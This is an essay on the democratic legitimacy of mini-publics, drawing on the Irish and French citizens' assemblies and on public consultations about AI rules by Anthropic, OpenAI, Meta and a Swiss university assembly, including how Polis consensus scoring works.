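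Lafont starts from the two features that make mini-publics attractive. Random selection makes the members a mirror of the public, and the briefings and discussion act as a filter, turning raw opinions into considered ones. Advocates of giving mini-publics power can appeal to either feature, but she thinks neither appeal works.

If we should obey a mini-public because deliberation filters its members' opinions and so leads to better decisions, it is unclear why the members need to resemble the public. Experts might do better, and so might a group that included well-informed foreigners or left out people likely to be biased, as courts do when they select juries. If the public's unfiltered opinions deserve no special hearing, it is also unclear why the public should vote in elections, and the argument's defenders don't want to go that far.

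Lafont argues that we shouldn't obey a mini-public just because its members are like us. She accepts that they are ordinary citizens, unlikely to have hidden agendas. But to speak for us they would also have to share our values, and a sample that represents a divided public can't share everyone's. She points out that someone who trusts Planned Parenthood on reproductive health can't also trust the Pro-Life Action League when it recommends the opposite. That person would need to know which side the majority of a mini-public took before trusting it, and if they read its reasons and agreed with them, they would be trusting their own judgement.

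The members may be like most people when they arrive, if not like every individual. But the discussion is meant to change their minds, and when it does, they no longer think like the public they came from. Lafont concludes that the filter of deliberation undermines the assembly's ability to mirror the public. If the members then claim to be the voice of the people, she calls it "usurpation". She thinks this is harder to spot than when a politician does it, because the members did resemble the public at first.

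Asking everyone else to accept the members' conclusion would therefore be asking for blind deference. In her later book, quoted in Mansbridge's *A Citizen-Centered Theory* (2020), Lafont defines deference as blind when people cannot control those who decide for them, and so have no reason to assume that they would have reached the same decision themselves with the relevant information. Lafont admits that people may have good reasons to defer blindly, but when they do, they are no longer governing themselves.

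Lafont also thinks bypassing the public is bad strategy. Pettit had proposed that a commission, partly representative of the public, should oversee criminal sentencing, so that politicians could not exploit anger about a horrific crime. Lafont replies that the rest of the public would remain just as easy to manipulate. She argues that people are better protected when they have settled an issue for themselves than when a commission has settled it for them. Most Europeans, for example, firmly reject the death penalty, and no politician could easily talk them into bringing it back.

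Lafont's objection implies that the circularity is a worse problem for outsiders than for an assembly's members. The conclusion at least follows the members' final preferences, but outsiders have to live with it without having been persuaded by the deliberation.

### Testing the replies on the Irish votes

Lafont's opponents can reasonably answer part of this. People constantly rely on others to save time, and an ordinary citizen who has spent five weekends deliberating on abortion may be a better guide than a party leader. If that citizen also explains her reasons in public, people who rely on her aren't doing so completely blindly.

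But the Irish votes show that this is little help to a voter who disagrees. Twelve members wanted to keep Article 40.3.3 in full. They had heard the same witnesses as the other 79, so a voter who opposed abortion had no obvious reason to think that she would have ended up with the majority. Trusting "people like me" gave even less guidance on whether to remove the article or replace it. The members voted 50 to 39 to replace it, but the parliamentary committee that considered the assembly's report agreed with the minority.

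The proportions don't match well either. In the assembly, 87 per cent of those voting rejected the existing article, compared with about 66 per cent of voters in the referendum. The comparison is rough, because a member who wanted only a small amendment would have voted against keeping the article in full but might have voted no in 2018. The gap may also have arisen because the discussions changed members' minds, or because the members differed from the public from the start. Without a record of their initial opinions, we can't tell which. The 64 per cent who supported abortion without restriction shouldn't be compared with the 66 per cent, because they were answering a question about what the law should say, which the referendum left open.

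Mansbridge challenges the idea that deference is either blind or not. In her view, legitimacy has several sources and no institution fully achieves any of them, so all democratic legitimacy is partial. People already defer to courts and central banks that they don't directly control. She thinks deference to a mini-public isn't blind if citizens decide to give it some power, can monitor it and can take the power away. She still agrees with Lafont that mini-publics should remain almost entirely advisory for now.

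In Ireland, an elected parliament set up the assembly, its members deliberated in public, a committee examined their report, and voters decided in a referendum. Each step added something the others lacked. Without the referendum, the assembly's recommendation would still have had some claim to respect, though much less.

Mansbridge's account is less helpful when the stages disagree. If the 50 to 39 vote had been binding, it would have had some legitimacy, but she gives no way to judge whether it would have had enough to change a constitution. Saward had raised a similar question about how closely a discussion must approach the ideal. The power to abolish mini-publics later would also do little to reassure someone already bound by a decision she rejects. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) replies to her critics by distinguishing political, reflective and informational blind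 deference. The distinction is useful here because a voter can rely on an assembly for facts and still decide for herself how to vote.

Using an assembly to inform a later vote is the most promising reply, and Lafont largely accepts it. She thinks mini-publics can help minorities challenge public opinion, warn people about decisions they have barely noticed, or show that a government is ignoring what most people want. If most Irish voters already wanted change in 2016, the assembly served the last of these purposes, because it could show reluctant politicians that support survived five weekends of evidence and objections. If most voters were undecided or opposed, the assembly's votes gave them a reason to reconsider.

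But this only works if people hear about the assembly. Lafont acknowledges that voters who know nothing of the members' reasons will vote on their raw opinions, and the benefit of the discussions will be lost. In *Towards a More Robust, but Limited and Contingent Defence*, Bächtiger and Goldberg (2020) think that mini-publics have only a muted effect on public debate in polarised societies with partisan media. The French convention gives their pessimism some support.

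### The convention in France

In November 2018, protesters in yellow vests began occupying roundabouts across France to oppose a planned increase in the carbon tax and other measures they thought unfair to the poor. After months of protests, President Emmanuel Macron took up a proposal from a group of activists and announced the Citizens' Convention for Climate. Most of what follows comes from a study by Giraudet and colleagues, who belonged to a team of 30 researchers that observed the convention.

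The prime minister set the convention's members the task of proposing ways to cut emissions by at least 40 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". He also chose the two heads of the governance committee, both from think tanks, and they appointed 13 more people from business, unions, universities and other organisations. Two committee seats rotated among the convention's members. The committee set the agenda, invited speakers and appointed 19 technical advisers and 6 legal advisers.

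The organisers of the French convention began with 300,000 random phone numbers and chose members to match the population by age, education, region and other characteristics. They did not select members by their attitudes to climate change. The members' political opinions were fairly typical, but they were more worried about the environment than the public was, as might be expected of people who agreed to spend six weekends discussing climate change. They later asked for a seventh weekend. The researchers count 159 official participants, slightly more than the planned 150.

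Between October 2019 and June 2020, the French convention's members produced 150 measures, working in five groups on housing, transport, food, consumption, and production and work. They then approved 149, rejecting only a 28-hour working week, which many members thought unrealistic.

### Who wrote the measures

The prime minister had called the convention a "co-construction" of solutions, without explaining the term. It usually means that citizens and officials make a policy together and share responsibility for it. Giraudet and colleagues asked whether the professionals had contributed so much that the measures were no longer the citizens' own.

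They found that the convention's organisers and advisers had a lot of influence over its discussions. The governance committee organised the groups around energy demand, which left energy supply, including the future of nuclear power, largely out of the discussion. It chose most of the speakers itself and ignored some of the members' requests. Experts who disagreed took turns to speak but had no chance to challenge each other's evidence. Some advisers pushed for measures they liked or dismissed others, and facilitators did not always step in.

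The voting procedure also helped the measures to pass. Members learned the rules only a few hours before they began voting, and they voted on 44 blocks of measures instead of on each measure. Anyone who wanted to vote against a single measure had to reject its whole block. All but one of the 43 approved blocks received at least 85 per cent of the vote. The researchers think voting in blocks contributed to these high figures, although members' trust in the other groups' work probably did too.

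But the members twice changed the organisers' agenda, more dramatically over the carbon tax. At the first session, 72 of the 136 members who answered a survey supported raising it. At the second, while economists were discussing its pros and cons, a few members angrily interrupted to say that they were not there to make up for the government's failures. Nobody brought up the tax again. At the final session, 57 per cent of those who took part in a vote supported waiting five years before discussing any increase, and 28 per cent opposed it.

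The episode shows that members could resist the organisers, but it isn't a good example of persuasion by reasons. Members barely argued about the tax, but opinion still moved. A few confident speakers may have made it uncomfortable to disagree. Members may also have decided that supporting the tax would bring back the protests, which is a good reason. The researchers also had some influence, because one of the protesting members cited a question from their survey as proof of a hidden plan to get the tax approved. The researchers later accepted that a few questions could seem biased, and reworded them.

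Members of the French convention learned a great deal from experts and were grateful to them. Of 65 who answered the final survey, 92 per cent named the invited experts among their most important sources. Many said publicly that the opening talk by Valérie Masson-Delmotte, a climate scientist, had radically changed their attitude to climate change. Giraudet and colleagues report that experts strongly shaped the measures on buildings and European farm policy. Experts had much less influence on lower speed limits and rules for the food industry, and the proposal to make "ecocide" a crime went beyond what the prime minister had asked for.

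The researchers conclude that professional help was essential but that the citizens "retain full responsibility" for the result. The evidence for this is mixed. Most members felt that the professionals helped them express their own ideas, but 27 of the 63 who answered also said that invited experts had proposed measures they hadn't thought of. People can take responsibility for an idea someone else suggested, as a minister does for a bill civil servants drafted, but it is much harder to take responsibility for options nobody mentioned. The members could refuse to discuss the carbon tax because it was on the agenda, whereas few may have noticed what the agenda left out. A second convention with different organisers would have shown how much this mattered.

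### The promise to pass proposals on unfiltered

Macron had promised to send the proposals "without filter" to a referendum, parliament or the government. In return, he wanted measures that were ready to become law, which is why the convention needed legal advisers. A week after the final session he accepted 146 of the 149 and vetoed the rest. He thought a change to the preamble of the constitution would put protecting nature above all liberties, and that a 4 per cent tax on dividends would make France less competitive. He also rejected a lower speed limit on motorways, saying he had made a similar mistake before. The speed limit had been the least popular measure the convention approved, with 60 per cent of the vote.

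The government then rewrote many of the other proposals before sending a bill to parliament. It estimated that the measures would achieve between half and two-thirds of the target, but the High Council on Climate, an advisory body, thought the figure was lower. Deputies in the National Assembly proposed over 7,000 amendments, and parliament passed the law in July 2021.

Parliament was entitled to amend the bill, since voters had elected it and the president could not promise its votes. The vetoes and the government's rewriting are harder to reconcile with his promise of "without filter". The convention met again in February 2021 to grade the government's follow-up, and gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10. About 20 members repeatedly gave zero, even on measures where the advisers judged that the government had done fairly well, so the average partly reflects a protest. Members still gave citizens'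 assemblies 7.6 for their potential to improve democracy in France.

### The referendum the members refused

The prime minister's letter allowed the members to recommend a referendum on their measures, although the president would make the final decision. Several organisers encouraged them to do so. The members asked for referendums on two changes to the constitution and on the crime of ecocide, but between 60 and 80 per cent voted against holding one on their other measures. Macron took up only one of the constitutional changes, and he couldn't get the parliamentary support to put it to voters.

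Some members argued that the public would not be as "enlightened" as they had become. Lafont had warned about almost exactly this. The members had changed their minds during the convention and treated the change as a reason not to ask people who hadn't been there. Others feared that people would use the vote to punish Macron, or dreaded having to campaign for the measures, which they had never agreed to do.

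The French convention's members had paid little attention to the public before then. They left most of the about 3,400 contributions sent through the convention's website unused, saying they already had too much to read. At the first session, only 19 per cent of those surveyed said they would speak for the broader public, while 36 per cent said they would speak for themselves.

In a national survey in spring 2020, 22 per cent of people had heard of the convention, and by the autumn only 42 per cent had. Of those who had heard of it by then, 74 per cent doubted that its members were representative. Yet when the researchers described the measures that the convention had considered for a referendum, more than 65 per cent supported each of them.

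The members might therefore have won the referendum they refused, which would have made it harder for the government to weaken their measures. But surveys are a poor guide to how people would have voted after a campaign in which opponents spent weeks explaining what the measures would cost. The French public never heard that argument in full, so its support remained as untested as the raw opinions the convention was supposed to improve on.

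## Public votes on an AI's rules: Anthropic in 2023 and OpenAI in 2025

Members of the French convention spent seven weekends together, and some came to think the public was less enlightened than they were. Two AI developers have instead consulted people who never met. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Two years later OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank a chatbot's answers. Both methods gave participants little chance to influence one another and left many choices to the organisers.

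### Collecting the statements

Anthropic trains its models partly on a constitution, a written list of principles for how they should behave. In its method, Constitutional AI, a model writes two responses to a request, and a model judges which better fits one of the principles. Training on many of these judgements makes the preferred kind of response more likely. Anthropic compiled its own constitution from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

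*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project drew an AI's principles from the public. They recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. They screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Only 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public.

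Participants used Polis, an online platform where people write short statements and vote on one another's. They could agree, disagree or pass, and they had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person.

The researchers began with 21 "seed" statements, because people in pilots without any had been confused about what to propose. Seven seeds drew on Anthropic's existing constitution. The researchers tried to vary the others, which included one that gave priority to marginalised communities and one that protected free speech even when the content might be harmful.

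They doubt that the seeds affected the result much, since there were eventually 275 statements and the first few voters were the most likely to see the seeds. This reasoning is more convincing about how people voted than about the ideas they submitted. Everyone read other people's statements before writing one, so early participants could have passed on a seed's subject or wording to people who never saw it. Running the process again with different seeds would show whether this mattered.

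Moderation reduced the 1,127 statements to 275. Using criteria they had set in advance, the researchers removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, offensive, irrelevant, or too badly phrased to understand. Where they could, they rewrote a statement instead of deleting it. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because changing a model's constitution would not give it a way to report crimes. That was a sensible technical reason, but it also meant participants could not vote on the contentious question of whether a chatbot should inform on its users.

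### Scoring agreement across groups

If the researchers had kept only the most popular statements, one large group of like-minded people could have determined the whole constitution. Polis is designed to prevent this. It first places voters on a two-dimensional map using principal components analysis, so that people who vote alike appear close together. It then divides the map into groups by k-means clustering, which assigns each voter to the nearest of several centre points, moves each centre to the average position of its voters, and repeats until the groups settle. In this vote, Polis produced two groups, with roughly two-thirds of the voters in one and a third in the other.

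Each statement then gets a score called group-aware consensus, which multiplies together the estimated chances that a random member of each group agrees with it:

score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

Each additional group adds another probability to multiply. Polis estimates each probability by dividing the number of people in the group who agree, plus 1, by the number who voted, plus 2. This keeps a group from counting as completely for or against when only one or two of its members have voted.

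Suppose two groups of 50 vote on whether a chatbot should keep its opinions about politicians to itself. If 40 agree in group A and 30 in group B, the score is (41/52) × (31/52), or about 0.47. The table compares this with two other ways the 70 agreeing votes could be divided between the groups.

| Agree in group A | Agree in group B | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 70% | 0.48 |
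| 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 70% | 0.47 |
| 50 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 70% | 0.40 |

The statement that most of group B rejects scores lowest, although its overall majority is the same. The penalty can be much larger when the group that rejects the statement is small. If 68 of the 80 people in one group agree, and 2 of the 20 in the other, the majority is still 70 per cent but the score falls to 0.11.

The lowest score that got a statement into the public constitution was 0.723, so none of these examples would have qualified. A statement needed the support of about 85 per cent of each group, or higher support in one to make up for lower support in the other. If less than about 72 per cent of either group agreed, the statement failed even if the other group was unanimous. This protects a minority from rules that only the majority wants, but it also lets just over a quarter of the smaller group, about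 a tenth of all the voters, block a rule that everyone else supported.

The Polis score rewards agreement across groups by multiplying their levels of support, whereas *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) scores a statement by its support in whichever group likes it least. A statement supported by 95 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other gets a higher Polis score than one supported by 70 per cent of each (about 0.57 against 0.49), because strong support in one group can make up for weaker support in the other. The second statement scores higher under the *Chain of Alignment* rule. Both rules are defensible, but the participants didn't choose between them.

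Both methods also depend on how people are grouped. Konya and colleagues compared groups defined in advance by characteristics such as age, religion and political party, whereas Polis finds groups in the votes themselves. A minority that votes like everyone else on most statements won't form its own Polis group. Suppose Polis finds two groups of 50, each with two blind members, and all four blind people reject a statement about images that everyone else supports. The statement would still score 0.89 and go into the constitution.

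### Turning votes into a constitution

The researchers still had to decide how many statements to keep. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas. This made training less likely to go wrong and the two constitutions easier to compare. But the number of ideas in Anthropic's document then determined how much agreement a public statement needed for inclusion.

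Three of the researchers merged similar statements so that an idea would not count several times because several people had submitted it. They then reworded the results to suit the training method, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They tried to change as little as possible, but this rewording changed the meaning. Someone who wants a chatbot to be respectful might not want the most respectful answer every time, if a blunter one would be more useful.

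The public's constitution and Anthropic's shared roughly half their concepts. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. More than half its principles described good behaviour to encourage, while Anthropic's principles were aimed more at preventing bad behaviour.

Most votes were lopsided, and Huang and colleagues suggest that public participation in AI could "potentially transcend partisan divides". The votes are weak evidence for this, because few people would vote against a principle like respect. The researchers recognise that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it. Konya and colleagues make the related criticism that, in Constitutional AI, a model deciding which response "has the most good qualities" is making a value judgement that the public has not made.

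In their own method, the public votes on objectives, and experts then write precise rules for achieving them. They tested it on questions to chatbots about mental health, with about 600 members of the public and seven mental health experts. At least 96 per cent of the public supported each set of objectives, with a margin of error of 2 points. The approach fits Landwehr's suggestion that people's abstract aims are more stable than their views about means. But the experts had a great deal of influence, because they rewrote the objectives before the final vote as well as writing the rules. Support may have been so high partly because the objectives left the difficult choices to the experts.

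### What happened to the models

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the other training data and the random seeds. The models were about equally capable. The model trained on the public's constitution scored 72.3 per cent on a test of general knowledge and 85.6 per cent on school mathematics, while the model trained on Anthropic's scored 72.4 and 85.2. People who chatted with both models found no significant difference in helpfulness.

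The models differed by a barely significant 22 points in a rating of how harmless they were. It is unclear which model this favours, because the score is labelled "harmlessness" in the paper's text and "harmfulness" in its table.

The clearest difference was in bias. The researchers tested whether a model relies on stereotypes by asking it questions that don't give enough information to answer. For example, a question might mention an old man and a young man and ask which was confused by his phone. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories tested. The improvement was comparatively large on disability, which the researchers think may reflect the public's principles on accessibility.

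This is good evidence that the wording of a constitution affects a model's bias, but it doesn't show that involving the public reduces that bias. If Anthropic's staff had written the same principles, training would have produced the same model. One could test the effect of participation by having several samples of the public and several groups of staff each write a constitution, then comparing the resulting models.

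Another test compared the models' answers to political survey questions with those of Americans. The public model matched every political group, from the very conservative to the very liberal, 2 to 3 percentage points less well than the other model did. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give opinions. A model that answers less like the public may still be what the public asked for, since people can want a chatbot to be impartial without wanting to be impartial themselves. On questions with a factual answer, the public model was more forthcoming. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

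### Votes without much reflection

Polis gave participants little opportunity to change their minds. A new statement might make them think, but they couldn't discuss it with its author, and the organisers provided no expert evidence or small-group discussion. Other consultations on AI give people more opportunity to reconsider their views. For example, participants in Meta's forums deliberate before answering, and a method called the moral graph asks people which changes in values are improvements.

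The circularity is therefore less serious here. In terms of List's model, people probably left with preferences close to the ones they brought, so comparing the constitution with the votes is a real test. Huang and colleagues also published the votes and their analysis, so outsiders can try a different threshold and see which principles would have survived. Some circularity remains, because some participants must have formed an opinion only when they read a statement, and its wording could have influenced them, much as the briefings did in the town.

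The drawback is that participants may not have thought carefully about their answers. Someone could agree with the seed statement about protecting free speech and also with another seed, "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", without noticing that they conflict. In a discussion, somebody would probably have pointed this out. The researchers didn't ask participants which principle should take priority and left such trade-offs to the model. They suggest that future projects let participants deliberate and show them examples of how models behave.

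The organisers also kept most of their power over the result. In the town, they could change it by choosing a briefing that changed people's minds. The organisers of a Polis vote can change it without changing anyone's mind, by deciding which statements to merge and where to set the cutoff. Outsiders can detect this kind of influence more easily, provided the organisers publish their decisions. It is much harder to know what participants would have proposed after seeing different seed statements.

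### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares this document with the views of about 1,000 people. About a third of them lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

Participants didn't read the Spec. Each saw between 5 and 20 chatbot requests that OpenAI had chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. They ranked four possible responses to each request and explained their choices. One response came from OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and OpenAI had generated the other three to cover a range of opinions. Participants also rated OpenAI's criteria for a good response and wrote their own.

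OpenAI gave its participants the concrete examples that Anthropic's experiment had lacked. It is easy to agree that a chatbot should be unbiased, and seeing four answers to a question about an election may help someone work out what she means by "unbiased". But Anthropic's participants could propose a rule on any subject, while OpenAI's could suggest their own criteria only for the requests OpenAI had picked. OpenAI acknowledges that its choice of requests shaped the feedback.

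To compare people's rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had an AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, use the Spec to rank the same responses. People agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent doesn't measure how well the Spec itself matches people's views. OpenAI notes that the ranking model had already trained on data related to human preferences, so it might often have agreed with participants without reading the Spec. Having the model rank the responses again without the Spec would show how much difference the Spec made.

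OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In the first, an AI model looked for patterns, drafted changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the ranking model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and a model checked them against participants' written explanations. The researcher inferred that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

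### Who decided what to change

OpenAI's staff adopted some of the proposals and postponed or rejected others. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by an AI consultancy, quotes one adopted change. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of an individual or demographic group to manipulate them. The new wording allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on the same condition, and adds that this applies to any topic, politician or party. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also reports that OpenAI updated its rules on political content.

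That change mostly clarified an existing permission. According to OwnYourAI, many participants also wanted to allow political content tailored to particular audiences, and a large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI rejected tailored political content because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale, and postponed allowing erotica until it had done more work on safeguards.

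These were good reasons, but they arose from how OpenAI had designed the survey. A participant judging a single message has no reason to think about what would happen if someone sent out millions. OpenAI says that participants judged erotica, for instance, without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on the chatbot. Staff weighed such risks afterwards, without the participants, in what OpenAI calls "deliberation during the review". If participants had heard about the dangers of targeted persuasion and still wanted to allow it, OpenAI would have found their view harder to set aside.

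Public opinion also counted for less on the most important rules. The October 2025 version of the Spec gives every instruction a level of authority (OpenAI, 2025). Nobody outside the company can override "root" rules, such as those against helping to build weapons of mass destruction, while users can override a "guideline" just by the way they write a request. OpenAI says that public input is less likely to change rules with higher authority. The public therefore has most influence over settings that users can often change for themselves. This influence matters because many people never change a default. Few would want a survey of 1,000 people to relax the rules on biological weapons, but limiting public influence in this way leaves the company to decide which rules users can't override.

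The Irish public could vote down the assembly's proposals, but participants in OpenAI's survey had no vote on the final Model Spec, and the company could reject what they proposed. OpenAI published the survey data, so outsiders can at least check its interpretation.

OpenAI soon appeared to adopt the public's preference on erotica. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would soon generate erotica for verified adults (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). This doesn't show that the survey persuaded the company. According to OwnYourAI's summary, allowing erotica was already in line with OpenAI's intentions, so it might have made the same announcement without surveying the public.

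### Public input in 2026

OpenAI says public opinion has continued to influence its rules. In a February 2025 post, it had already credited earlier pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules and model behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says "many changes" since the first version came from public feedback. It mentions feedback forms, public criticism and "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs".

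The post doesn't identify which changes came from which source, so readers can't tell how much consulting ordinary people contributed compared with complaints from users or critics. According to the post, anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, dozens of employees have written parts of the text, and staff from across the company approve the final version. By OpenAI's account, public input did enter the Spec, but only after its employees had approved it.

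There is less evidence about Anthropic. Huang and colleagues trained a model on the public's constitution as an experiment, and their 2024 paper can't show how much of that constitution Anthropic kept in its later ones.

Even when a public proposal becomes a written rule, models may not follow it. Huang and colleagues could not directly measure whether their model followed its constitution. *SpecEval* (2025) audited how well 16 models from six developers followed published rules for their behaviour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84 per cent on Anthropic's constitution, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79 per cent. GPT-4.1 did worse on some important rules, including the one against political manipulation. OpenAI had cited that same risk when it refused to allow tailored political content.

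## Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies on AI

Anthropic and OpenAI collected opinions that participants had little chance to discuss. Meta has used deliberative polls, in which people read a briefing and talk in small groups between two surveys. In Switzerland, two universities held a citizens' assembly on AI. Discussion addresses the main weakness of the online votes, but it also brings back the circularity of shaping the preferences being counted. This problem is worse for AI than it was for abortion or immigration, because many people have hardly any opinion on AI questions until somebody briefs them.

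### Meta's forum on chatbots

Meta calls its deliberative polls Community Forums and runs them with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin directs. The October 2023 forum asked what principles should guide how chatbots interact with users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla et al., 2024) reports that 1,545 people took part over a weekend in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Meta chose the countries, and participants in each one deliberated separately in that country's language.

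The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people, of whom 5,476 said they were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and kept the other 1,502 as a control group. Since the controls had also volunteered, this is a fairer comparison than one between volunteers and everybody else. But only 39 per cent of those invited completed the process, compared with 74 per cent of the controls (1,108 people), so the two groups could still differ. In Germany, their initial ratings differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals, although the gap was less than a point on a 0-to-10 scale for all but one of these.

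Participants discussed 38 proposals, grouped under twelve questions, with arguments for and against each. An advisory committee vetted the briefing and supplied many of the experts who answered participants' questions. Meta says in its general description of the forums that it develops the materials with Stanford and outside experts, and it calls the panellists "industry experts". The twelve questions did not include whether companies should release such chatbots at all.

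These were the largest shifts between the two surveys:

| Opinion | Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed using past conversations without telling the user | United States | 36% | 52% |
| Wanted chatbots to be humanlike | Spain | 38% | 54% |
| Wanted a chatbot with an entertaining personality to stick to that role | United States | 43% | 58% |
| Wanted chatbots as humanlike as possible if users know | Spain | 46% | 62% |
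| Wanted chatbots to say they are bots in every answer | Spain | 22% | 6% |

The table doesn't adjust for changes in the control group, which can matter a good deal. One proposal would let chatbots use a person's emotional cues to offer support, provided the person knows. German participants' average rating of it rose by 0.40 points, or by 0.62 relative to the controls, who had become less favourable. In Brazil the rating rose by 0.48, but this did not differ significantly from the change among the controls.

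The results on humanlike chatbots also show that the briefing can't have been the only influence. Support rose by 16 points in Spain but only 4 in the United States and 1 in Brazil, and it fell by 2 in Germany, although participants in all four countries discussed the same proposals. The Spanish panel of experts may have been more persuasive, or the discussions may have gone differently. Chang and colleagues promise further analysis of why people changed their minds.

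Opinions about honesty were much steadier. Before the forum, majorities in all four countries already opposed making chatbots as humanlike as possible without telling users, and those majorities grew afterwards. Landwehr would expect this stability because wanting to know what one is dealing with is a general aim.

### What the companies changed

Meta published the results in April 2024, partly, it said, so that other companies, researchers and governments could use them (Broxmeyer, 2024, *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*). Meta has since reported, in *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, last updated in March 2026, that the forum guided features such as notifications that tell users about AI activity. It said the forum also informed its strategy on what chatbots remember and helped a team decide that AI agents should have a more neutral style by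 default.

This is more than many consultations can show, but the account is Meta's own, and Meta doesn't explain what the teams would have done without the forum. That matters for the decision on memory, where Meta cites an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users are aware of it. Chang and colleagues' figures support this, with 74 to 84 per cent of participants in each country agreeing after deliberation. But 67 to 78 per cent had agreed beforehand, and in Brazil and Germany support fell slightly. An ordinary survey would have given Meta much the same answer, which suits a company planning to build chatbots with memories.

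A finding that went against a company's commercial interests would be a better test. After deliberating, more than 70 per cent of participants in every country wanted chatbots to offer friendly companionship only, and no romantic relationships. Meta's list of the forum's effects doesn't mention this. Meta does say that an earlier forum, on bullying in virtual reality, played a direct role in its adding a specific feature, "mute assist", which uses automatic speech detection in public virtual worlds.

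Meta held another forum on AI in October 2024, with 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations, provided users can see and control what happens. They also preferred agents adapted to their own culture over standardised ones. *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* says that Meta promised to disclose more about how it uses the results, and that the lab would call past participants to tell them. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* doesn't mention any product changes. It presents the results as public support for "a vision for personalized AI", which is also Meta's vision.

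In November 2025 Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta in an industry-wide forum on AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the 503 participants, from the United States and India, were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to these if the user had to approve the final step. They also wanted agents to ask people about their cultural norms instead of guessing.

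Neither Stanford's summary nor Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* gives before-and-after figures for these opinions or names anything a company changed as a result. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored the importance of the company's existing priorities. That may well be true, but if a forum only ever confirms what its sponsors already planned, nobody can tell whether it influences them.

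Participants had no way to stop the companies from ignoring every result. In a poll on legislation, the options at least come from elected politicians. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one such poll from October 2025, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals in Colorado's act on decision-making algorithms. Voters who dislike such an act can replace the legislators, but they have no similar power over Meta.

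### The Swiss assembly

The AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised the assembly in French-speaking Switzerland with the University of Geneva in November 2025, without company backing. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses from the Federal Statistical Office, and 734 people answered a questionnaire about AI. Of these, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers picked 40 of them by a lottery weighted to match the population on age, sex, education and political position.

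The group became less typical at each stage. Only about 10 per cent of those contacted replied, and the organisers think the technical subject put off people who felt they knew too little about it. The 177 volunteers were more likely than other respondents to have a degree and less likely to be on the political right (7 per cent against 11). The weighted lottery corrected some of this, but it could not include people who had not replied. The organisers also warn that in a group of 40, a few refusals can noticeably change how many members come from each canton.

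On the first weekend, members heard from experts, questioned two national politicians and identified eight clusters of issues. On the second weekend, they reduced these to five, wrote objectives for each and agreed on proposals, voting where necessary. Editors changed the wording on a large screen while members watched. Because the organisers had not supplied a list of proposals, members had far more control over the agenda than participants in Meta's forum, who could only rate the proposals they were given.

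The members produced 20 proposals. They wanted a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also asked for a label to certify human-made work and a right for authors to refuse to let AI use their work. In a preamble, they called AI a "good servant, bad master" and opposed letting it make decisions in people's place.

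Another proposal calls for lasting government funding for AI research and names EPFL as a possible recipient. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center gave the opening lecture and was one of the main speakers on the second day, and the Center co-funded the assembly with the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz. Nothing suggests that he lobbied for the money, and members may have reasonably decided on their own that public research is a good alternative to dependence on large companies. But they had spent two weekends as guests of a research centre, learning about AI largely from one of its professors, and were unlikely to come away thinking that such research mattered less.

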